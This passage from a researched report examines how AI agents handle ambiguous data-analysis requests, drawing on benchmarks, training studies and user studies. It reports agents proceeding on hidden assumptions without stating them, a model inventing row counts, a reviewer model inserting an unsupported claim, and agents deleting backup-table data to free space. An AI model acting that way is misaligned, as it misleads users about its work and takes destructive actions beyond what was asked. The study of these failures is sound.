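All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones as data-science agents that had to build a predictive model from a data set. In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent should predict. For example, in a task that originally asked for the number of bicycle rentals, they renamed that column `val_1`, added a plausible decoy called `val_2`, and asked the agent to "predict value." In another 61 tasks, the column was clear but the researchers removed the scoring rule, so the agent couldn't tell, for instance, whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

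The agents were not invited to ask questions in this part of the experiment, but they could still point out the problem. Stoisser and colleagues used a language model to check whether each agent's reasoning or code mentioned it. The results for the tasks with a hidden column were as follows.

| Model | Mentioned the ambiguity explicitly | Hinted at it | Did not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 11% |
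| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 48% |

Four of the five models never mentioned that the scoring rule was missing, and the fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, hinted at it in 9% of runs. In both sets of tasks, at most 4% of final answers presented the choice as one the user could correct.

Each explanation therefore seems to be true of a different gap. The agents often recognized that two columns with meaningless names were a problem, but carried on anyway. They seem not to have noticed that the scoring rule was missing, though an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced it. The question about trading volume is probably closer to the missing scoring rule, because "volume" looks like an ordinary word with an obvious meaning, while meaningless column names look like a mistake in the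 file.

Stoisser and colleagues then let the agents ask one question before starting. When the instructions only offered this option, GPT-5.4 asked in every task with a missing scoring rule, but it also asked in 87% of the original tasks, which stated the rule. When the instructions added that the agent should ask only if it couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and that unnecessary questions carried a penalty, GPT-5.4 never asked in either set of tasks. The instructions affected whether it asked much more than the ambiguity did. Earlier, *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) similarly found that a model asked too often on AmbigQA when asking was on its list of possible actions.

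Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better. Under the stricter instructions, it asked in 94% of the tasks with a hidden column and 70% of those with a missing scoring rule, and it never asked in the fully specified versions. Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask. That is a fair description of the five models as a group, but it is too pessimistic about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in a broader test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was complete, and the other contained a single problem that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so an agent that always asked would score zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Missing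 and ambiguous instructions were only two of the eight types of problem, which also included broken tools, so the scores don't directly measure how well models handle ambiguity. But Liu and colleagues found that the ability to recognize when to refuse or ask was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, which suggests that models won't necessarily ask better questions as they get better at solving tasks.

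### How training can favor a guess

Training is the most common explanation for why a model recognizes ambiguity but answers anyway. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it on preferences. Raters rank two or more possible replies to a conversation, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the replies that raters would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the rankings directly.

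Suppose 100 raters see the question about trading volume, and 60 take it to mean dollars while 40 take it to mean shares. They compare a correct figure for dollar volume with a clarifying question. The 60 prefer the figure because it is what they wanted, so it wins 60 to 40 even if all the others prefer the clarifying question. If the raters could answer the clarifying question and see the next response, all 100 could get the right figure. But they choose one turn before asking would help. Raters who have no particular reading in mind may favor the figure even more strongly, because it is complete and looks correct.

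Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer this explanation as speculation, and Su and Cardie give a similar one. Outsiders can't check it directly for the leading commercial models without the preference data and the versions of each model from before and after training, but experiments on open models and public data support parts of it.

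One piece of evidence comes from preference data. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of ranked replies, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. These figures cover all questions, including offers of further help, not just clarifying ones. The researchers also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional support conversations. The longer they trained it, the less its clarifying questions coincided with where human supporters had asked them (a correlation of −0.78). But the questions did not become rarer, appearing in about 0.5% of the model's turns before the preference training and 0.9% after it, compared with 3% for the human supporters. In this model, the training seems to have affected the timing of clarifying questions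 more than their number.

### Rewarding what happens next

If the explanation is right, scoring replies by what happens later should produce more and better questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi tested this on AmbigQA with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. After training each model to ask clarifying questions, they trained it further on rankings of those questions. One set of rankings came from an existing reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. For the other set, a simulated user replied to each clarifying question, the system gave its final answer, and the ranking depended on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. The scores below (F1, out of 100) show how well the final answers matched the correct answers for all readings of each question.

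| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly, never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no ranking | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the later outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking questions with the reward model helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, while ranking them by the later outcome helped all three by about five points or more. This shows that judging single replies is a poor way to identify useful questions. The comparison does not show whether the reward model scores answers higher than questions, because it only ranked questions against each other.

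In a second experiment in the same paper, the models could either ask or answer. The researchers ranked both kinds of reply by the later outcome, with ties going to the direct answer. After training on these rankings, Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions it received, up from 12%. The other two models rose from about 40% to around 60%. The training made the models ask more often, but they were not much better at choosing when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched the human labels of which questions were ambiguous 54% of the time, compared with 52% for random decisions that asked equally often.

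Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, got better results on questions about financial tables. A typical one asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses that can reduce future taxes) when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. They began with Qwen2.5-7B and trained it to imitate conversations that included clarifying questions. Afterward it still answered every test question directly. They then trained it with rewards of two kinds. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

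gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it)

Here y is the correct answer, and P is the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives it. If learning that the user meant 2019 raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. If the user's reply doesn't change the probability, the gain is zero. The second reward is for deciding whether to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly, but it still gets a separate reward if the answer is correct.

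The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.58 to 0.80. When Li and colleagues removed the second reward, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions, so the system depends on someone having labeled the training questions as ambiguous or clear. Only 16% of the questions in this data set are ambiguous, so at these rates about three in five of the model's requests for clarification would be about questions that were already clear.

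Other researchers penalize premature answers much more heavily. *When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points when the model answers too early and 0.8 when it asks a question that covers none of the missing details, and awards 1 point for a question that covers all of them. Developers choose these values, and different values will produce a model that asks more or less often.

### Reasoning training and the definite answer

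Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. In the usual single-turn setup, nobody can reply to a clarifying question, so a model gets no reward for asking one but might get a reward for guessing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of such training using more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, many of them underspecified. In one, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram for their dog and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model passed if it asked for clarification, pointed out what was missing, expressed uncertainty or said that it didn't know.

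To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models withheld an answer 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics problems with a missing premise, and often invented the missing information. Allowing one of them, s1.1, to reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but made it no better, and sometimes worse, at withholding answers. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, as with the agents that mentioned the hidden column and then picked one.

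Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Their results complicate the explanation based on raters' preferences. Preference training generally made the model more willing to hold back from answering, and the later stage, which used problems with checkable answers, made it less willing. For questions that lacked necessary context, this willingness fell most sharply earlier, when the model learned to imitate example replies. The researchers suggest that those examples included few underspecified questions. If so, a model can learn to answer such questions even if raters never rejected a clarifying question.

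These models are now old, and reasoning may not have the same effect in newer ones. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) compared more recent models and found that a model can be good at clarification without an explicit reasoning mode, and that highly accurate models aren't always good at recognizing when to ask. Instructions can help too. Kirichenko and colleagues got both ordinary and reasoning models to hold back more often by describing the relevant situations in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

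### What developers tell models to do

Developers don't want models to ask about everything, and some of their written guidance explicitly favors assumptions. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its May 2024 guidelines for model behavior, told models to ask rather than guess when a live user's request was noticeably unclear, but by default not to ask if no one was there to reply. OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction for developers who want more independent agents, which tells the model not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed and document it afterward. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can take a lot of time. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to reverse.

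There is a good case for answering without asking. If 16% of questions are ambiguous, as in the data set that Li and colleagues used, a model that always asked would do so unnecessarily 84% of the time. Asking can also make the answers worse. Li and colleagues tested a method that always asked the user a standard clarifying question, and its answer score was 0.18, compared with 0.31 for the same model answering directly. Unnecessary questions are also often trivial. In the experiment by Stoisser and colleagues, 88% of the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about fully specified column tasks were about style.

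But under the guidance for independent agents, they should also make their assumptions clear, and the agents in that experiment often didn't. When the column was hidden, the share of final answers that named the chosen column or otherwise stated the assumption ranged from 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75% for Gemini 3 Flash. When the scoring rule was missing, GPT-5.4 stated its assumption in 18% of its answers, and the other four models never did.

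## Why an answer to the wrong question looks correct

KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, a small informal test from September 2026, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a file of 40 orders, 22 of which had arrived, and asked for the average delivery time. The model answered 2.6 days, counting from the day each parcel left the warehouse. The average is 6.1 days when counted from the day the customer ordered. KDnuggets treats 6.1 as the only right answer, which is too strict, because a warehouse manager could well mean the time from dispatch. But the question was about how long customers wait, and a reader couldn't tell from the headline figure that it measured only the time from dispatch.

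A wrong reading differs from a calculation error, in which the program fails to carry out its own reading. The 22 delivered orders took a total of 57 days from warehouse to door, so a program that divided by all 40 orders would have reported 1.4 days. A wrong reading also differs from fabrication, in which the model writes a number that no program computed. The same reply stated that 22 of 50 orders had delivery dates and 28 did not, although the file had only 40 rows. A reader could find the calculation error by checking the division and the fabrication by counting the rows. The 2.6 days would pass both checks because it is the correct average of the numbers the model chose.

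### What the usual checks test

If a program runs, its code is valid and the columns it uses exist, but it can still answer the wrong question. For example, it will run whether it subtracts the order date or the shipping date from the delivery date. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* that automated tools that look for wrong SQL don't catch a model silently choosing one reading of a question, because the SQL is correct for that reading.

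Recalculating the figure tests the arithmetic. A colleague who subtracts the same two columns in a spreadsheet will also get 2.6. The check is more useful if the colleague starts from the question and hasn't seen the program, since they may choose the order date and get 6.1. The mismatch would lead them to the two definitions.

Checking whether a result is plausible rules out only readings that give absurd figures, and 2.6 and 6.1 days are both ordinary delivery times. Sometimes the results differ enough for this check to work. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about how many accounts in North Bohemia had made transactions with a particular bank. Counting every matching row gives 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Someone who knew roughly how many accounts the region had would question the larger figure.

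People also look less closely at results they expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, ran an experiment with 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. After seeing six real studies in which similar programs helped, the applicants estimated the effect of a fictional teaching program from data in which a test score of 99 meant the score was missing. For some applicants, forgetting to remove the 99s made the program look helpful, and for others it made the program look harmful. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when it produced the unexpected result. The experiment tested people's own coding errors, but people would presumably also check less closely when a wrong reading of a question gives a number they expect.

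A chart doesn't independently check the answer, because it plots whatever the program calculated. A line labeled "average delivery time" looks equally tidy with either starting date, and the weekly averages will be consistent with the overall average either way.

### When repeated answers agree

Another common check is to ask the same question several times and trust an answer that keeps coming back. Suppose a question has two readings, and on each independent run the model adopts one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. The chance that n runs all adopt the same reading is

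pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model picks one reading 95% of the time, ten runs will all agree about 60% of the time.

| Share of runs with the more common reading | Chance that ten runs all agree | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing both readings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 7 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 14 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 59 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 299 |

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear. Suppose half of a user's questions have one reading, which the model always adopts, and the other half have two readings, which it adopts 95% and 5% of the time. If ten runs on a question agree, the chance that it is ambiguous falls only from 50% to 37%. Repeated runs reveal ambiguity much more reliably when the split is more even. In the experiment on trading volume, Claude Sonnet and the Codex agents answered the same ambiguous question. Ten runs of Claude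 Sonnet would almost certainly have produced both measures, but ten Codex runs, at the rate observed, would all have counted shares about 75% of the time.

Xu and colleagues found that, in practice, sampling a model several times often failed to produce both readings of an ambiguous request. They wrote requests that each left one calculation choice open and took five samples per request from each of four recent models. No model produced both readings for more than 14 of the 55 requests.

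Comparing model families helps if their habits differ, as Sonnet's and Codex's do on volume, but families can also share a habit. Xu and colleagues used two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and on 17 questions from an existing benchmark, all four chose the same reading, which differed from the benchmark's.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a model's answers may vary when the question is ambiguous or when the model doesn't know the answer. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that disagreement among runs or models is guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when the question is unambiguous. The 2025 work also found that measures of disagreement did little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

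Some methods try to tell whether answers vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model is uncertain. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the answers vary. If the answers differ between versions but stay the same when the model repeats a single version, the question is the likely cause. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures how much the interpretations vary instead, because answers also depend on what the model knows. It reports better detection of ambiguity with less computation. For the delivery file, this would mean asking the model to list the possible meanings of "delivery time" before calculating any of them. The method still depends on the model listing the meaning the user intended.

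### Models that review their own work

KDnuggets also pasted each answer into a new session with the same file and asked the model to verify every number for an executive presentation. The review of the delivery report corrected the invented counts, from 50 to 40 and from 28 to 18, but it approved the 2.6 days. It also approved the faulty inference that shipping was getting faster. Most of the latest orders had not arrived, so only the fast ones had a delivery time. In a file on Olympic athletes, the original answer was that height barely mattered for winning medals, and the usable rows supported this. The review replaced it with a claim that taller athletes did better, without running any code. The test covered only three small files and a handful of reviews, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

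Controlled studies use problems with definite answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. In their setup, one model keeps producing solutions until a checking model accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the improvement is

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

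Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

The same formula suggests why having a second model review the answers may not help with an ambiguous question. Suppose 60 of every 100 correctly calculated answers use the reading the user intended, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the answers under either reading. It accepts 54 answers with the intended reading and 36 with the other, so the intended reading's share is still 60% and the gain is zero. A reviewer that accepts one reading more often could raise or lower that share, depending on whether that is the reading the user intended.

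*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those reviews combined with one by a different model found 56.7%. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining models. Song also excluded some records because their origin or completeness was in doubt. A planted error is there in the material for a reviewer to find, but an answer to the wrong question, such as "Average delivery time: 2.6 days", doesn't contradict the file or the code.

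Models may also favor their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that six models preferred their own answers to those of others, and that this preference was 7.09 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) examined 37,448 pairs of answers and found that only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded a control baseline, which suggests that much of it is poor judgment rather than bias. Even an unbiased reviewer, like the AI reviewers in the volume experiment, would not know which reading of the question the user wanted.

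### People who check AI analyses

The person who asked knows what they wanted, so they have the best chance of catching a misreading of the question. User studies suggest that people miss many such problems, although in most of them participants checked answers to questions supplied by researchers.

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of data from a fictional TV company. The participants saw a plain-language description of each method and repeated warnings that the AI often made mistakes, and the three who did best earned a bonus. Even so, they did not catch any flaw consistently. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

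Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 more people. When the description set out each step separately, eight of nine caught the pricing flaw. When it also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine did, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. These groups are too small to settle which format is better. The results showed more clearly that participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, though they could have spotted this from their own work. An interpretation of the question that the answer never mentions is similarly easy to miss. The researchers hid the code, so the study can't show whether participants would have caught coding errors more often.

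Experienced analysts can also adopt the AI's reading of a question while checking its answer. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed 22 people at a software company checking output from Code Interpreter, an early data-analysis tool from OpenAI. Participants could see the data, the code and a written goal that was more detailed than the prompt the AI received. Across 52 checks, 39 of them on flawed analyses, they noticed a possible problem in 34. These counts combine misread prompts, misread data and faulty calculations. In one task, the AI had added up the quantities of returned items when the goal called for the number of different products. One participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be, saw that the AI's result matched, and approved it.

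Better explanations help people catch some errors. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people rated ten statements about online shopping data from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four statements were wrong. One described shoppers aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had left out the age filter. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw the code and its output, and a third saw a panel listing the steps of the analysis.

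| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Panel of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong statements no lower than the correct ones. The panel marked each inconsistency in red, so its impressive result does not show that participants could find inconsistencies themselves. A wrong reading of the question can leave no inconsistency to mark. Both kinds of explanation also made people more confident in correct calculations. They might do the same for a correct calculation of the wrong measure, but the experiment did not test this.

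Specialists working on their own data tend to check results against the original data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science to study tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the results, and four opened a separate viewer to do so. One rejected the agent's summary plots because they didn't show the actual cells.

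A user can make a similar check on a table by working out one row by hand. In the KDnuggets file, a customer placed order 1001 on January 1, the parcel left the warehouse on January 3, and it arrived on January 5. If the user expects a delivery time of four days for that order and the program gives two, the program has interpreted "delivery time" differently from the user. The check takes a minute, but it works only if the user decides what to expect before looking at the program's figure.

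None of these studies varied how confident the answer sounded, so they can't show how much wording matters. KDnuggets observed that its model used the same confident tone for correct and incorrect verdicts. Hugie and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was right.

### Benchmarks that accept one answer

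Developers face the same difficulty when they test models. A text-to-SQL benchmark usually compares the result of the model's query with a single reference result. If the question is ambiguous, the benchmark can reject a valid reading or give credit to a model that only guessed the intended one.

Xu and colleagues measured the first effect on BIRD, a widely used benchmark. They selected 79 questions for which two readings seemed valid but gave different results, and tested four models on them. For example, the reference answer to "Who is the tallest superhero?" is one name, although two heroes tie. Of the models' answers, 25% matched the reference. Of the 236 that didn't, 99 were correct for the other reading, and accepting both readings raised accuracy to 57%. The researchers found that another reading changed the answer for about one in ten questions in BIRD's development set, so the effect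 on a model's overall BIRD score would be much smaller.

Whether a guess succeeds can depend on who wrote the question. When a question asks for the highest or lowest value and several rows tie, the reference queries written for BIRD and for Spider, another benchmark, nearly always return one row. Spider also includes 247 such questions from two older collections, and only 21 of their reference queries return one row. A model that always returned a single row would do well on the questions written for the two benchmarks and badly on the older ones, even though its skill at SQL was the same.

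Reference answers can also be plainly wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited 498 questions from BIRD and 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark. They found problems in 52.8% of the BIRD questions and 62.8% of the Spider questions. Ambiguity, including unclear instructions about the output format, affected about 15% of the questions in each set. Other problems included faulty queries and mistaken background information, so the overall rates don't measure ambiguity alone.

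They then took 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that had problems, and retested 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Some answers that lost credit had repeated the annotators' mistakes. Others may have lost it because the question had changed. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to joint first.

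A faulty query can also match the reference by luck. One question asked for the slowest lap in a race, and the original reference query sorted the times as text. This works when every lap takes less than ten minutes, but it can fail with longer laps because "11:00" comes before "2:00" as text. Jin and Zhu added an eleven-minute lap to the database so that queries with this flaw would fail.

The two studies differ on what counts as an alternative reading and what counts as an error. One BIRD question asks how many banned playing cards have a white border. The reference answer is 258, the number of matching rows, but some cards appear in several rows and there are only 89 different cards. Xu and colleagues accept both counts as readings of the question, whereas Jin and Zhu generally treat a failure to remove such duplicates as a mistake. Jin and Zhu's stricter view is more convincing for this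 question, since few people asking it would want to count the same card several times. If they are right, some of the 99 answers that Xu and colleagues reclassified as acceptable were the only correct ones.

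## What a wrong reading costs

The harm from a silent choice can be small or large, depending on whether someone notices that the reading was wrong. If the person who asked for the average delivery time realizes that 2.6 days can't be how long customers wait, they ask again and lose a few minutes. If nobody notices, the shop might promise delivery within three days and then disappoint most of its customers.

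### The expected cost of a silent choice

Let p be the chance that the model picks the reading the user meant, and d the chance that someone notices if it doesn't. Let r be the cost of redoing the work and L the harm if nobody notices. The expected cost of a silent choice is

(1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

In an invented example, p = 0.7, d = 0.5, r = 20 minutes and L = 600 minutes, or ten hours of wasted work. The expected time lost is 0.3 × (10 + 300), or 93 minutes per question. Only 3 of those minutes come from repeating requests, and the other 90 come from unnoticed errors. The next table changes only the harm, L.

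| Harm if nobody notices (L) | Expected cost | Share from unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 75% |
| 10 hours | 93 minutes | 97% |
| 100 hours | 903 minutes | 99.7% |

As the stakes rise, the time spent redoing work soon becomes negligible compared with the time lost to unnoticed errors. In the ten-hour case, users would have to notice about 97% of wrong readings before repeated requests took as much time as unnoticed errors, and people in the checking studies noticed a far smaller share of problems. Halving the time needed to redo the work would save a minute and a half per question. Raising the chance of noticing a wrong reading from 50% to 60% would save about 17 minutes, and raising the chance of a correct first reading from 70% to 80% would save 31.

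L is an average, so it can hide a small chance of disaster among many harmless mistakes. It is zero when the wrong reading leads to the same decision as the right one. The formula also covers only one question, whereas a program that runs every month, or a prompt applied to a thousand records, repeats the same choice each time.

### When a quick guess is cheaper

Much data analysis is exploration, where a wrong answer does little damage. Suppose an analyst wants a rough chart of sales by region, a second attempt takes one minute, and an unnoticed misreading wastes five minutes. With the same p and d as before, a silent choice wastes 0.9 minutes on average. Reading and answering a clarifying question could easily take that long, and the analyst would have to do it even in the 70% of cases where the guess would have been right.

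Some users do want quick answers. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), 14 physicians queried a hospital database through two interfaces. One answered every question immediately and explained its interpretation. The other was conversational, and could ask for clarification and take follow-up questions. Twelve physicians preferred the conversational interface for real work. The other two would use both, depending on the task, and liked the immediate one for simple questions. One participant also pointed out that people can refine a vague question as they look at the responses. A wrong first guess can therefore be useful, which the formula doesn't account for.

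A user who spots a wrong average can ask again, but a wrong guess does more harm if someone copies the chart into a budget proposal, or if the model changes the data instead of just reading them. For example, a request to free up space in a database can leave open whether old backups may be deleted. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) included such a task, and in 72 trials the backup table lost data because agents treated it as the easiest space to reclaim. In ClickHouse, one of the database systems tested, a command can restore a deleted table, but by default only for 480 seconds, so a user who notices a missing table after ten minutes is too late to use it.

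### Correcting the model in later turns

The effort of redoing the work depends partly on how well the model uses details that arrive late. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this on 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces. The first piece of each instruction gave the general aim, and each of the others added a detail. A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, the models also received each original instruction in a single message. In a third version, they received all the pieces together as a list, to check whether the rewording mattered. Each combination of model, instruction and version ran ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

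Performance across the six tasks fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived gradually, and it fell more in the text-to-SQL task. The table shows the percentage of correct queries for four of the models and the average for all 15.

| Model | Original request | All details in a list | At most one detail per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3 | 95.5 | 51.3 |
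| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.9 | 81.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Average of 15 models | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |

The models did nearly as well with the list as with the original request, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Laban and Hayashi found that models often wrote a full answer before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on that first attempt. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

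Results also became much less consistent, with an average gap of about 50 points between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction. Repeating all the details in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when it got everything at the start. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message. Someone who notices that the model has counted delivery times from dispatch may get a better answer by asking the whole question again than by adding "I meant from the order date."

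The experiment doesn't test that correction directly, though. The simulated user only supplied the next detail and never objected to a wrong assumption. Real users can also give several details at once.

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team retested the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a smaller loss when ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answered questions using retrieved documents. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had said and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. These were factual questions rather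 than calculations, and several of the models were older, so the smaller loss doesn't show that the problem is mostly solved in newer models.

Two other papers are more encouraging. In *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, failed every third-turn question that depended on earlier turns when the software withheld those turns. When it included the previous two turns, they got 87.6% to 100% right. Some failures in conversation may therefore come from the software around a model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the performance gap between instructions given gradually and instructions given all at once, but its simulated user never took back anything it had said.

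A user who corrects a wrong reading is taking something back, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*. In 514 dialogues, the user withdrew or replaced part of a request after the model had written its first query. All 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, responded to the change at least 94.9% of the time, but only about 45% to 55% of the revised queries were correct.

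The first of those figures overstates the models' success, because a model got credit for dropping or changing any part of its query, even the wrong part. The main difficulty seems to have been working out which condition the user had withdrawn. Most models did worst when the user only removed a condition, even though this produced the simplest queries. The second figure may make the models look worse than they are, because the dialogues build on questions from BIRD, where Jin and Zhu found many faulty reference answers. Some of the errors probably have nothing to do with the revision.

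A model's unstated interpretation can also persist when the user changes another part of the question. In one of the dialogues, the user asked which coaches had "disappointing seasons" between 2000 and 2010. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took this to mean a losing record and used each coach's own wins and losses, but the reference answer used the team's full-season record. When the user then asked for all years, the model removed the dates and kept its definition, so both answers counted as wrong. The coach's own record is arguably the better reading of a question about coaches. But a user who wanted the team's record would now have two wrong lists, and might find the second more convincing because the model had correctly made the change they asked for.

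Lee and colleagues saw errors spread in this way with real users. They reviewed 186 answers that GPT-5.4 had given the physicians in the conversational interface and judged 52 of them wrong. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, the model had reused a mistake from earlier in the conversation, such as a wrong definition of the patient group, without checking it. An early error that nobody notices can affect several later results, which raises L.

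There is little data on how much time users lose. In tests before that study, GPT-5.4 took an average of 3.2 seconds to answer a question, so most of r is probably the time the user spends finding the problem, rewording the request and checking the new result. Of 42 exchanges in which the model asked for clarification, 36 took a single round. Two ended without a reply because the session stopped, but it is impossible to tell from the logs whether those users had given up.

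### Documented cases

Few public cases link serious harm to an undefined term in a request to a model. The clearest come from the US government, and their details are known because a lawsuit and a news investigation revealed the prompts. A company that made a bad decision after a similar mistake might never discover the cause, and would have little reason to publish it if it did. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

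In early 2025, executive orders required U.S. federal agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). At the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and archives, Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), used ChatGPT to look for DEI-related grants among those that the agency's staff had not linked to DEI. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), Fox submitted a short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation. The prompt did not define DEI, and Fox did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

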